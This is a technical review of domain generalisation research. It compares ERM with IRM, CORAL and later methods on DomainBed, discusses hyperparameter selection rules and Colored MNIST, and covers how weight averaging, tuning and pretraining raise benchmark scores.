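| Network and training images | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered | 75.8 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 35.0 | 35.8 | 62.4 |
| ResNet-18, augmented | 75.8 | 79.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 | 62.8 |
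| ResNet-50, unaltered | 78.6 | 83.2 | 67.7 | 41.5 | 41.4 | 66.0 |
| ResNet-50, augmented | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 66.6 |

The larger network adds 3.7 points on average and augmentation adds 0.5. The averages include the two MNIST datasets, which use neither ResNet nor augmentation and so have the same scores in every row. On the other five datasets, the larger network adds about five points.

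Augmentation helped mainly on Terra Incognita, where it raised accuracy by almost five points, and slightly reduced accuracy on Office-Home and DomainNet. The gain on Terra Incognita may be because random greyscale and colour changes resemble the difference between infrared and ordinary camera-trap pictures. The networks had already seen augmented images during pretraining, which probably makes the measured benefit smaller.

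Network size usually affects accuracy far more than the choice of algorithm does. A paper that tested a new algorithm on ResNet-50 and compared it with older ResNet-18 scores could therefore report a gain of several points even if the algorithm contributed nothing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that an ImageNet-pretrained network's accuracy in new environments depends mainly on its original ImageNet accuracy.

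It is less clear why ERM transfers as well as it does. A standard theory of domain adaptation bounds the error in a new environment by the training error plus a measure of how much the training and new environments differ. *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2022) examined many ERM models on three datasets and found that this theory did not tightly explain their accuracy.

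### Fourteen algorithms under equal conditions

The next table gives accuracy in per cent under training-domain validation. An average that leaves out DomainNet, calculated from the published scores for the other six datasets, shows how much DomainNet affects the overall average.

| Method | How it differs from ERM | DomainNet | Other six | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | | 40.9 | 70.9 | 66.6 |
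| CORAL | Matches feature means and covariances | 41.5 | 71.8 | 67.5 |
| SagNet | Randomises style and keeps content | 40.3 | 71.8 | 67.2 |
| Mixup | Blends examples from different environments | 39.2 | 71.4 | 66.7 |
| MLDG | Uses meta-learning to practise transfer between training environments | 41.2 | 71.0 | 66.7 |
| MTL | Gives the classifier a summary of the environment | 40.6 | 70.5 | 66.2 |
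| ARM | Computes that summary with a second network | 35.5 | 71.2 | 66.1 |
| DANN | Matches features by training against an opposing network | 38.3 | 70.7 | 66.1 |
| RSC | Discards the most active features | 38.9 | 70.6 | 66.1 |
| CDANN | Applies DANN's matching separately for each label | 38.3 | 70.2 | 65.6 |
| V-REx | Penalises the variance of the risks | 33.6 | 71.0 | 65.6 |
| IRM | Uses the IRMv1 gradient penalty | 33.9 | 70.6 | 65.4 |
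| GroupDRO | Gives more weight to environments with larger errors | 33.3 | 70.1 | 64.8 |
| MMD | Matches feature distributions with a kernel-based distance | 23.4 | 70.0 | 63.3 |

The low scores at the bottom of the table come mostly from DomainNet. Without it, all fourteen methods score within two points of one another. MMD's score on DomainNet has a standard error of 9.5 points, which suggests that at least one of the three repetitions failed almost completely.

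IRM's result depends just as much on DomainNet. Its average across the seven datasets is 1.2 points below ERM's, and its 7.0-point deficit on DomainNet accounts for 1.0 of those points.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | IRM minus ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 52.0 ± 0.1 | +0.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 97.7 ± 0.1 | −0.3 |
| VLCS | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 78.5 ± 0.5 | +1.0 |
| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 83.5 ± 0.8 | −2.0 |
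| Office-Home | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 64.3 ± 2.2 | −2.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 47.6 ± 0.8 | +1.5 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 33.9 ± 2.8 | −7.0 |

On the other six datasets, IRM beats ERM on three and trails it on three, and its average is about a quarter of a point lower. These results give no reason to prefer IRM on photographs, but they do not show that it is generally harmful. Its large standard errors on Office-Home and DomainNet suggest that it was less reliable than ERM at a fixed search budget.

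IRM also did little better than ERM on Colored MNIST, the task its inventors designed for it, scoring 10.2% against 10.0% when the reversed-colour environment was held out. The selection rule picks networks that are accurate on data like the training data, where using colour helps.

### Why tuned methods resemble ERM

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain the similar scores by noting that most of the methods behave like ERM under some settings. IRMv1, for example, becomes ERM when its penalty weight $\lambda$ is zero. *Fishr* (2021), which introduced a later penalty method, notes the same limit and warns that a high $\lambda$ can cause underfitting. If the penalty does not help, a hyperparameter search can therefore select settings that make the method close to ERM.

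The search for IRM draws the penalty weight $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 100,000, with equal probability for each factor of ten. The weight is therefore never exactly zero, but one draw in six is below 1. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, a weight of 1 would be negligible because the ERM rule has a total penalty of only 0.0036.

IRM can also approach ERM when it has a long warm-up, the period before the penalty reaches full weight. DomainBed draws the number of warm-up steps between 1 and 10,000, again on a logarithmic scale. Training lasts 5,000 steps on most of the datasets, according to *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026), which still follows DomainBed's protocol. About 7.5% of draws have a warm-up longer than 5,000 steps, so the full penalty never takes effect in those runs. *Weighted Risk Invariance* had to shorten the warm-up in its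 shorter runs because IRM and V-REx would otherwise nearly always have finished training before the warm-up ended.

Together, these two routes make about 23% of random draws close to ERM, or roughly four of the 19 in each search. The chance that a search contains none is below 1%. This explains how IRM can stay close to ERM even if its penalty is useless. It may also explain why IRM tends to be slightly worse and more variable, since its search tries about four combinations of learning rate and batch size for ERM-like training, while ERM's search tries 20.

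For the same reason, a tie with ERM is weak evidence about the penalty itself. The penalty may have barely affected the selected network. Measuring its effect would require comparing runs at several fixed values of $\lambda$, whereas DomainBed compares the outcomes of whole hyperparameter searches.

### CORAL and the one-point claim

CORAL, short for "correlation alignment", has the highest average in DomainBed. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, designed this version for domain adaptation, where the learner has labelled pictures from a source environment and unlabelled ones from the target. For a layer that produces $d$ features, with covariance matrices $C_S$ in the source and $C_T$ in the target, their penalty is

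$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_S - C_T\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Suppose that two features each have variance 1 in both environments, but their correlation is 0.5 in one and $-0.5$ in the other. The two off-diagonal entries differ by 1, so the penalty is $2/16 = 0.125$.

A network could minimise the penalty alone by giving every picture the same features, so Sun and Saenko add it to the classification loss, with a weight that makes the two terms roughly equal at the end of training. On a set of office objects from three image sources, this raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 72.1%. In domain generalisation there are no target pictures to train on, so DomainBed's version matches the training environments with one another. It also matches the feature means.

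CORAL assumes that useful features have similar distributions in every environment, which rules out the true cause in the three-variable example. This assumption evidently did little if any harm in DomainBed, where CORAL matched or beat ERM on all seven datasets under training-domain validation. Its largest lead was 2.2 points, on Office-Home.

In the abstract, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no algorithm in DomainBed beats ERM by more than one point under the same conditions. The body of the paper extends this to each of the selection rules. Their own results contradict the broader claim:

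| Selection rule | ERM | CORAL | Lead of CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 66.6 | 67.5 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.2 | 65.0 | 1.8 |
| Oracle | 68.7 | 69.2 | 0.5 |

CORAL is the only method that exceeds the limit. Almost two-thirds of its 1.8-point lead comes from Terra Incognita and Colored MNIST, where scores varied widely between repetitions.

The DomainBed paper also reports that no improvement over ERM is statistically significant in a t-test at the 5% level. This presumably refers to the overall averages, because CORAL's lead on Office-Home alone is about five times its standard error. If the datasets vary independently, the published errors imply a standard error of roughly 0.5 points for the 1.8-point lead. With three repetitions, a lead must be around three standard errors to be significant, so the 1.8-point lead is close to the threshold. A test with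 so few repetitions can easily miss a real improvement of a point or two.

The size of CORAL's lead also depends on which datasets are averaged. Two of the seven are MNIST datasets, on which CORAL and ERM score the same under training-domain validation. Across the other five, CORAL leads by an average of 1.3 points. This is still a small gain, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend either ERM as a safe choice or CORAL because it has the highest average score.

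### What the negative result covers

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that nobody can prove in general that an algorithm fails to beat ERM. Such a claim holds only for a particular set of datasets, networks and search procedures, and readers must judge whether that setting is relevant to them. They released the code so that other researchers could improve the implementations. Ecosyste.ms' *Welcome to DomainBed*, a copy of the project's documentation, lists more than thirty algorithms and eleven datasets. Later methods have reported higher scores.

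In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on data that combine different types of input, such as video and sound. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods under training-domain validation and concluded that the specialised methods improve on ERM only marginally.

Their results are less favourable to ERM than this conclusion suggests. ERM averaged 69.9% at diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, while the best specialised method, MOOSA, averaged 78.2%. MOOSA's lead was only 1.0 point at judging the sentiment of video clips. Three of the eight methods averaged higher than ERM in all ten comparisons that used several training environments. The ranking of the methods did change a great deal between tasks, as Dong and colleagues emphasise. For instance, MBCD led in several of the action-recognition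 tests but came last in fault diagnosis.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ask whether some of their tasks are solvable. There may be no reason to expect a network that has seen only realistic pictures to recognise cartoons. Features that identify a digit at every angle may not exist either, since a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. The 98% scores on Rotated MNIST show that this is not an obstacle up to 75°, but they leave almost no room for a better method to score higher. For the harder datasets, nobody knows the highest accuracy that a method without test data could reach. Similar scores could mean that ERM is close to this limit, or that all fourteen methods are far below it.

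They also doubt that the datasets are realistic, since somebody who needed to classify cartoons would simply label a few. They suggest medical images from different hospitals or driving data from different cities as more useful tests. *Wilds* (2020), which introduced ten datasets with shifts from real applications, makes a similar criticism of earlier collections. It cites a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images. DomainBed has since added two of the *Wilds* datasets, one of satellite images and one of tissue samples for detecting tumours.

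Even a realistic benchmark could not prove that a method will work in a new environment, because every method, including ERM, depends on an assumption about that environment that nobody can test in advance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare this to Newton's theory of gravitation, which observations could refute but never prove.

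## Choosing hyperparameters without test data

In ordinary machine learning, a researcher sets aside some data from the same distribution as the test data and chooses the hyperparameters that do best on them. Domain generalisation provides no such data, so every selection rule has to assume some relation between the training environments and the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its hyperparameters. IRMv1, for example, can produce anything from the ERM predictor to a constant, depending on its penalty weight.

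### Three rules and their assumptions

Training-domain validation holds back part of the data from every training environment and picks the network with the highest accuracy on the combined held-back data. It assumes that the test environment resembles the training environments.

Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out each training environment in turn, trains a network on the rest and measures its accuracy on the held-out one. It picks the hyperparameters with the highest average accuracy and retrains with them on all the training environments. This method assumes that training and test environments come from the same population of environments, and that the goal is good average accuracy over that population.

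Oracle selection picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-back data from the test environment. This breaks the rules of domain generalisation, but it shows whether a search produced a good network. DomainBed limits the oracle to the final checkpoint of each run. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried limiting the number of test examples instead, but the results varied too much. Oracle scores can be too high, because test data guided the choice, or too low, because the limit rules out earlier checkpoints. On DomainNet, for example, IRM scored 28.0% under oracle selection and 33.9% under training-domain validation.

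### Colored MNIST with the reversed colours held out

In the original Colored MNIST task, colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. The digit matches the label 75% of the time in all three. The table shows how a rule that uses only colour and a rule that uses only the digit score on the data used by each selection method.

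| Predictor | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour rule | 85% | 85% | 10% |
| Digit rule | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Training-domain validation selects the colour rule, which then gets 10% accuracy in the test environment. Leave-one-domain-out validation also selects it, because colour correlates with the label in the same direction in both training environments. Holding out one of these environments also leaves IRM with only one to train on, so its penalty can't compare environments.

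DomainBed's results follow this pattern. The table shows the percentage accuracy in each hidden environment, and each environment is named by how often colour agrees with the label in it.

| Selection rule | Method | 90% hidden | 80% hidden | 10% hidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | ERM | 71.7 | 72.9 | 10.0 | 51.5 |
| | IRM | 72.5 | 73.3 | 10.2 | 52.0 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 50.0 | 50.1 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
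| | IRM | 46.7 | 51.2 | 23.1 | 40.3 |
| Oracle | ERM | 71.8 | 72.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 |
| | IRM | 72.0 | 72.5 | 58.5 | 67.7 |

*Invariance Learning based on Label Hierarchy* (2022) describes IRM's average accuracy of 52.0% as about the level of random guessing, but none of the three scores behind it is near 50%, and the score for the reversed colours is far below. Averaging also makes the effect of oracle selection look smaller. With oracle selection, IRM leads ERM by 9.9 points on average but by 29.8 points in the reversed-colour environment, and the two methods are almost level in the other two. IRM's 58.5% accuracy on the reversed colours is still only 8.5 points better than guessing and well short of the 75% achievable from the digit alone.

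Leave-one-domain-out has the lowest averages, probably because it selects settings under which training fails. When the 90% environment is hidden, a network trained on the 80% environment alone learns to use colour and scores about 10% on the reversed environment. A network trained on the reversed environment alone scores about 20% on the 80% environment. A network that has learned nothing scores higher, at 50% on both. This would explain why ERM drops from about 72% to 50% in the first two columns. IRM's 23.1% in the third has a standard error of 10.7 points, which is what one repetition near 50% and two near 10% would produce.

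### Two readings of the oracle result

One reading is that the penalty works, but the training data doesn't indicate how strongly to apply it. *Fishr* defends oracle selection, which uses test data to choose hyperparameters, on these grounds. The best penalty weight is small if the unstable correlations are still useful in the test environment and large if they are harmful. The paper adds that networks with equal accuracy on held-back training data can behave very differently elsewhere, and that selecting on test data is more realistic for applications.

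The other reading is that a method does not work if nobody can tune it without labelled test data. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2020) reports the argument that using labelled data from the test environment violates the setup, and that anyone who has such data would do better to train on it.

How much this matters in practice depends on how many labels the choice requires. Ten labelled examples from the reversed environment would be enough to tell the pure digit rule from the pure colour rule, with less than a one in a thousand chance of picking colour. People deploying a model can often label ten examples. But real candidates usually differ by a few points of accuracy, and telling them apart takes far more labels. A fair comparison would also let ERM use the same labels, for instance to retrain its last layer.

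No rule for choosing between saved networks without test data can always be right. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*. Suppose two saved networks disagree about one input. Two possible test environments each contain only that input, one labelled with the first network's answer and the other with the second's. The training data are the same in both cases, so any rule must sometimes choose the wrong network. This applies equally to ERM and IRM.

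The training data for Colored MNIST show that the label's correlation with colour is less stable than its correlation with the digit, but not how much further the colour correlation will shift. Relying on the digit protects against the worst case, whereas validation accuracy measures how well a model predicts in the training environments.

### How much better selection could help

Across the seven DomainBed datasets, ERM averages 68.7% accuracy under oracle selection and 66.6% under training-domain validation. This 2.1-point gap (the paper's text gives 2.3) is more than twice the largest lead that any method has over ERM under training-domain validation. About 90% of the gap comes from Terra Incognita, where oracle selection adds 6.9 points, and Colored MNIST, where it adds 6.3. The average gain on the other five datasets is 0.3 points.

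A larger hyperparameter search widens the gap between oracle selection and training-domain validation. On PACS, increasing the search from 20 trials to 100 raised ERM's oracle accuracy from 86.7% to 88.0% but did not improve its accuracy under training-domain validation. The extra trials produced better networks, but selecting by accuracy on the training environments did not find them.

Even under oracle selection, IRM trails ERM by 0.3 to 13.3 points on all six datasets other than Colored MNIST, so poor selection does not explain its results on photographs. The argument that IRM only needs a better selection rule therefore depends on Colored MNIST, which was built to contain a reversed spurious feature.

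### Selecting by measured invariance

Some researchers correct for the bias of validation accuracy by hand. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) chose the penalty weight by validation error but excluded the smallest weight because training with it would resemble ERM. Krueger and colleagues, who proposed V-REx, suggested tuning on a separate dataset whose environments are all available. This assumes that good settings carry over to other datasets.

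A more systematic approach is to measure how stable each network's features are. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, define the variation of a feature as the largest difference between its distributions in any two training environments, given the label. They average this over a network's features to get $V_f$ and select the network $f$ with the highest value of

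$$\text{Acc}_f - r_0 V_f,$$

where $\text{Acc}_f$ is its validation accuracy. The weight $r_0$ is the spread of accuracy divided by the spread of variation among networks within ten points of the best accuracy.

In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, the digit has a variation of 0, and colour has a variation of 0.1, the difference between 90% and 80%. The colour rule scores $0.85 - 0.1r_0$ and the digit rule scores 0.75, so the criterion picks the digit rule only if $r_0$ is above 1. The value of $r_0$ depends on which other networks are in the search.

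The theory behind the criterion assumes that an informative feature's variation over all environments is limited by some function of its variation in training. In Colored MNIST, colour's agreement with the label differs by 10 points between the two training environments and by 80 points over all three environments, so the function has to multiply the training variation by 8. Nobody could calculate that factor without knowing the test environment.

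Ye and colleagues tested the criterion on photographs, training 200 networks for each hidden environment with ERM, IRM and three other methods. Selecting by the criterion instead of by validation accuracy raised average test accuracy from 84.9% to 86.6% on PACS, from 67.1% to 68.1% on Office-Home and from 75.7% to 76.3% on VLCS. The criterion did better in nine of the twelve hidden environments, equally well in two and worse in one. Most of the improvement came from three environments, with gains of 2.2 to 3.9 points. The results have no error bars.

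In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) train two sets of features, one meant to be stable and one specific to each environment. They use held-out training data to select the network with the least dependence between the two sets, which should be independent given the label. The table compares one version of their method with ERM and IRM on Colored MNIST.

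| Method | Selected by | 90% hidden | 80% hidden | 10% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Validation accuracy | 71.8 | 72.8 | 10.0 |
| IRM | Validation accuracy | 72.4 | 72.8 | 10.0 |
| TCRI | Least dependence | 54.7 | 60.1 | 53.0 |
| TCRI | Oracle | 68.2 | 67.7 | 56.4 |

Salaudeen and Koyejo take the similar scores in the third row as evidence that the network uses information that is valid everywhere. But random guessing would also give similar scores everywhere, and 53.0% is close to chance. The comparison also changes both the training method and the selection rule, so it does not show how the new rule would affect IRM's results.

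### The 2024 invariance score

Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, propose a score for how invariant a featurizer is, whatever method produced it. It uses the density ratio that corrects for covariate shift. Suppose a featurizer's best predictions in hospital A are reweighted to match the mix of patients in hospital B. If the features are invariant, the average of these predictions must equal the average label in B. Let $q_\phi(e, e')$ be the average prediction when the rule comes from environment $e'$ and the mix of inputs from $e$. The score is

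$$Q_\phi = \frac{\sum_{e,e'} \big(q_\phi(e,e') - q_\phi(e,e)\big)^2}{\sum_{e,e'} \big(q_{\text{id}}(e,e') - q_{\text{id}}(e,e)\big)^2},$$

where "id" stands for using the raw input as the features. Lower scores mean more invariance. ERM always scores 1, so the score cannot rank ERM networks against each other. A featurizer that returns the same number for every input scores a perfect 0, and Tang and Liu accordingly advise weighing the score against accuracy. They do not treat the lowest score as the best choice.

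The score also compares only averages, so it cannot detect the spurious feature in Colored MNIST. In the two-bit version, both labels are equally common and the colour noise affects them equally. The average prediction is therefore zero in every environment for the colour rule, the digit rule and the raw input, which makes $Q_\phi$ zero divided by zero. For photographs, it is also difficult to estimate a density ratio between two sets of images.

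*On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) reports a strong correlation between accuracy and a different kind of invariance, in which predictions stay the same when an image is transformed. The paper measures this invariance on the test images, so using it to choose hyperparameters would require inputs that are not available in domain generalisation.

### Calibration and accuracy filters

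Calibration is a simpler measure. A network is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration in every environment is closely related to IRM's condition that a given output must mean the same thing everywhere. In Colored MNIST, a digit rule with 75% confidence is calibrated in both training environments, while a colour rule with 85% confidence differs from its actual accuracy by five percentage points in each.

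Calibration alone is a poor way to choose checkpoints. When Liu and colleagues selected Office-Home checkpoints only by calibration error, the selected checkpoint was from before the first training step in about 95% of runs, and its test accuracy was below 3%. They therefore consider only checkpoints within half a percentage point of the best validation accuracy, and rank these by calibration and by the probability given to the correct label. Wald and colleagues had proposed a similar filter in 2021.

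Across 360 runs on Office-Home and Terra Incognita, this rule improved calibration in the test environment. Accuracy rose by 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.50, so the rule may not have affected it. In a separate comparison on V-REx networks, choosing by training loss and the invariance penalty gave 70.1% accuracy on PACS, compared with 79.8% for ordinary validation. Adding an accuracy filter to that rule raised its accuracy to 80.0%.

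A narrow filter is safe on photographs, where Liu and colleagues found no clear loss of average accuracy. On Colored MNIST, the filter would remove networks that use the digit rule before they could be ranked, because that rule is ten percentage points less accurate than the colour rule on the training environments. A filter wide enough to keep these networks would also keep many that are simply worse.

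## What has raised benchmark scores since DomainBed

Scores on DomainBed's datasets have risen a good deal since 2021, mostly for reasons unrelated to invariance. Later papers usually drop the two MNIST datasets and average over the other five, where ERM originally scored 63.3%. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averages a network's weights over many training steps. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) tunes parts of ordinary training that DomainBed had left fixed. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (GGA; Ballas and Diou, 2025) looks for solutions on which the training environments agree. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Every row uses ResNet-50 except the last, which uses a vision transformer pretrained on web images.

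| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM in DomainBed | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 | |
| ERM rerun by Cha and colleagues | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 64.2 | 0.9 |
| GGA | 87.3 | 79.9 | 68.5 | 50.6 | 45.2 | 66.3 | 3.0 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 | 3.6 |
| ERM++ with the usual pretrained weights | 88.8 | 78.7 | 72.6 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 67.6 | 4.3 |
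| ERM++ | 89.8 | 78.0 | 74.7 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 68.9 | 5.6 |
| ERM++ with web-scale pretraining | 96.8 | 82.4 | 86.7 | 67.4 | 59.8 | 78.6 | 15.3 |

Some of the gain comes from longer training. Cha and colleagues found that DomainBed's 5,000 steps were too few for DomainNet, and that tripling the number of steps raised ERM's accuracy on that dataset by 3.1 points. SWAD's gain over their own rerun of ERM is 2.7 points.

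### Weight averaging

SWAD keeps the ERM objective but returns the average of the weights $\theta_t$ that the network had at every step in a window of training:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{t_e - t_s + 1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e}\theta_t.$$

The averaging window opens when the loss on held-out data from the training environments first stops improving. It closes when that loss has stayed 20% or 30% above its opening level, depending on the dataset. An older version of the method, which averages fewer snapshots from a fixed window, reached 65.6%.

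A model with one weight and a quadratic loss shows why averaging can help in an unseen environment. If the best weight there is $c$, then

$$\text{mean of } (\theta_t - c)^2 = (\bar\theta - c)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta_t).$$

Suppose training jumps between weights of 1 and 3, the best weight in the test environment is 4, and the loss is the squared distance from the best weight. The two weights have losses of 9 and 1, which average 5, but their mean, 2, has a loss of only 4. Averaging the weights removes the loss due to variance wherever the best weight lies, but it doesn't bring the mean weight any closer to the best one. It can therefore improve accuracy in every environment without making the predictor more invariant.

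Cha and colleagues attribute the gain to flatness, meaning that SWAD finds weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. They prove that the loss in a new environment is at most the worst training loss near the chosen weights, plus a term for how much the environments differ and a term for limited data. The proof assumes that one labelling rule holds everywhere, which excludes tasks like Colored MNIST. Flatness may be only part of the explanation. SAM, which also seeks flat solutions, averaged 64.5%, barely above the rerun of ERM, but its solutions were less flat than SWAD's. Teterwak and colleagues add that averaged weights stay closer to the pretrained ones and behave like an ensemble of networks.

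SWAD makes almost no use of environment labels. It can be combined with methods that do, such as CORAL, which matches features between environments. CORAL's lead over ERM was 1.2 points without SWAD and 0.4 points with it.

### Better tuning of ordinary training

ERM++ keeps the ERM objective too. For ResNet-50, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Start from ImageNet weights trained with AugMix, which teaches a network to give consistent answers for altered versions of a picture.
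2. Train only the new last layer for several hundred steps, so that its large early errors do not damage the pretrained features.
3. Train the whole network until validation accuracy stops improving, then cut the learning rate to a tenth. Do this twice, and stop at the third plateau.
4. Repeat the training with the same length and schedule, this time including the validation data.
5. Average the weights over the training steps.

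The procedure also lets the network's normalisation layers adapt to each batch, which adds noise and so discourages overfitting.

Teterwak and colleagues removed one component at a time. Average accuracy fell by 3.0 points without weight averaging, 1.3 without the AugMix weights and 1.2 without the validation data. No other removal lowered it by more than 0.6 points. The figure for weight averaging is uncertain because the published PACS score without it, 72.3%, is about ten points too low to fit the published average. Almost all the benefit of the validation data came from DomainNet, where including the data raised accuracy from 45.8% to 50.8%.

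Other methods add less to a stronger baseline. DIWA, which averages networks from many separate runs, improved on the rerun of ERM by 3.8 points but on ERM++ by only 0.4. For MIRO, which keeps a network's features close to the pretrained ones, the gain fell from 1.7 points to 0.5. The main comparison does not combine IRM with the ERM++ recipe, so it cannot show whether IRM would benefit as much as ERM did.

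### New training objectives

Early in training, GGA repeatedly makes small random changes to the weights. It keeps a change if the gradients from different environments point in more similar directions and the loss rises by less than 0.1. Ordinary training then continues. The idea is that a network which ignores the environment should receive the same gradient, on average, from each one, although a network can meet this condition and still depend on the environment.

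Ballas and Diou also added GGA to 17 existing methods. It improved most of them, often by about a point, but lowered IRM's average on four datasets by 2.1 points. They suggest that IRM cannot recover once GGA has disturbed its weights. However, they took the score for IRM alone from DomainBed instead of rerunning it, so differences in set-up may also have contributed to the drop.

New methods often change the network along with the objective. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that features may be stable across some environments but not all. Their network has six small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that decides how much each contributes to a prediction. Each expert matches features only between the environments it mainly serves. Their PACS results allow a rough division of the gain:

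| Change | Accuracy on PACS (%) |
|---|---|
| ERM with ResNet-50 | 83.8 |
| ERM with a small vision transformer | 86.2 |
| The same with experts, but no matching | 89.1 |
| Matching across all environments | 87.1 |
| Full method | 90.9 |

The architecture accounts for 5.3 points of the 7.1-point gain, and the training objective accounts for the other 1.8. Those 1.8 points depended on extra terms that made the router confident and balanced, since matching without these terms scored 89.0%. Matching features across all environments reduced accuracy by two points. This supports the argument against a single global invariance, although the test used feature matching rather than IRM's penalty.

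### IRM in recent comparisons

Many recent papers reprint IRM's DomainBed scores, which adds no new evidence. Two 2026 papers report different scores. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang froze a pretrained 18-layer network and trained a small network on its features. Nguyen and colleagues report results for ResNet-50.

| Dataset | ERM, Nguyen and colleagues | IRM, Nguyen and colleagues | ERM, Behnam and Wang | IRM, Behnam and Wang |
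|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 83.8 | 81.1 | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| VLCS | | | 74.3 | 74.5 |
| Office-Home | 66.6 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 56.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 38.7 | | |
| DomainNet | 41.6 | 30.6 | | |

The large deficits in the first comparison probably exaggerate IRM's weakness. IRM averages 52.2% over the four datasets in that comparison, about five points below its DomainBed average on the same datasets. CORAL's average is also about three points lower than in DomainBed, while ERM's is unchanged. Tuning the specialised methods less well than in DomainBed would produce this pattern.

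The ties in the second comparison are also weak evidence about the penalty. Behnam and Wang chose penalty weights between 0.5 and 5 by oracle selection. Weights that small may hardly affect training, since the successful Colored MNIST run used a weight of about 91,000. In their Colored MNIST test, IRM scored 21.3% and ERM 27.2%, with standard deviations above 11 points. When they trained the whole network on PACS with photographs held out, IRM scored 95.2% and ERM 95.1%. Their own method, which had led by two to four points with the frozen network, scored 95.0%.

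### What pretraining contributes

Changing the pretrained weights can affect scores more than changing the algorithm. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had suggested that accuracy in new environments depends mainly on a network's ImageNet accuracy, but the ERM++ experiments contradict this. Training from one set of ResNet-50 weights with 80.4% ImageNet accuracy gave an average of 62.3% on the five datasets, while training from the standard weights, with 76.1% ImageNet accuracy, gave 66.6%.

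The amount and kind of pretraining data had a larger effect. With a ViT-B vision transformer, ERM++ averaged 65.3% after pretraining on ImageNet, 76.9% after CLIP pretraining on 400 million captioned web images, and 78.6% after DINOv2 pretraining on 142 million unlabelled images. The network was the same size each time, so the gain came from the pretraining.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, argue that pretraining can leak information about the test environment. A network pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs has already learned much of what is useful for classifying photographs in a test environment. To measure this, they compared training only the last layer with training the whole network, which gave accuracies of 67.9% and 65.5% respectively on Office-Home. Learning new features from three environments had made the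 network less accurate on the fourth, so its accuracy there must come largely from ImageNet.

The effect depended on how closely the hidden environment resembled ImageNet. On PACS photographs, the two approaches scored 97.7% and 97.4%. On the sketches, which are much further from ImageNet by a standard measure of image similarity, training only the last layer scored 45.9% and full training scored 77.1%.

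Yu and colleagues recommend comparing algorithms on networks trained from scratch or pretrained without labels. With unlabelled pretraining, full training beat last-layer training on Office-Home, which they interpret as a sign of less leakage. Another possible reason is that features learned without labels are harder for a single layer to use. In one case, last-layer training reached only 7.5%. Pretraining is fine for somebody who just wants an accurate model, but it is a problem for a benchmark if knowledge the network already had is attributed to the training algorithm.

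Their second concern is that researchers who follow DomainBed's rules may still have used test results to decide which range of settings to search. Testing each trained network on several hidden environments makes this harder to exploit, because one choice has to suit them all. On NICO++, a set of photographs grouped by surroundings such as grass or water, oracle selection raised accuracy by 1.26 points when done for one environment at a time, and by 0.72 points when one network was chosen for three environments together.

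### Have web-trained models already seen the test environments?

Teterwak and colleagues looked for benchmark pictures in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images that they treated as representative of large pretraining sets. They took 200 pictures from each dataset, including two WILDS datasets, and checked by eye whether the closest match was the same picture. The table also gives CLIP's accuracy without any training on the benchmark, when it classifies a picture by comparing it with the class names.

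| Dataset | Duplicates found | CLIP, no further training | ERM++, ImageNet ResNet-50 | ERM++, CLIP | ERM++, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9% | 96.1 | 89.8 | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Office-Home | 8% | 82.3 | 74.7 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| DomainNet | 7.5% | 57.7 | 50.8 | 61.1 | 59.8 |
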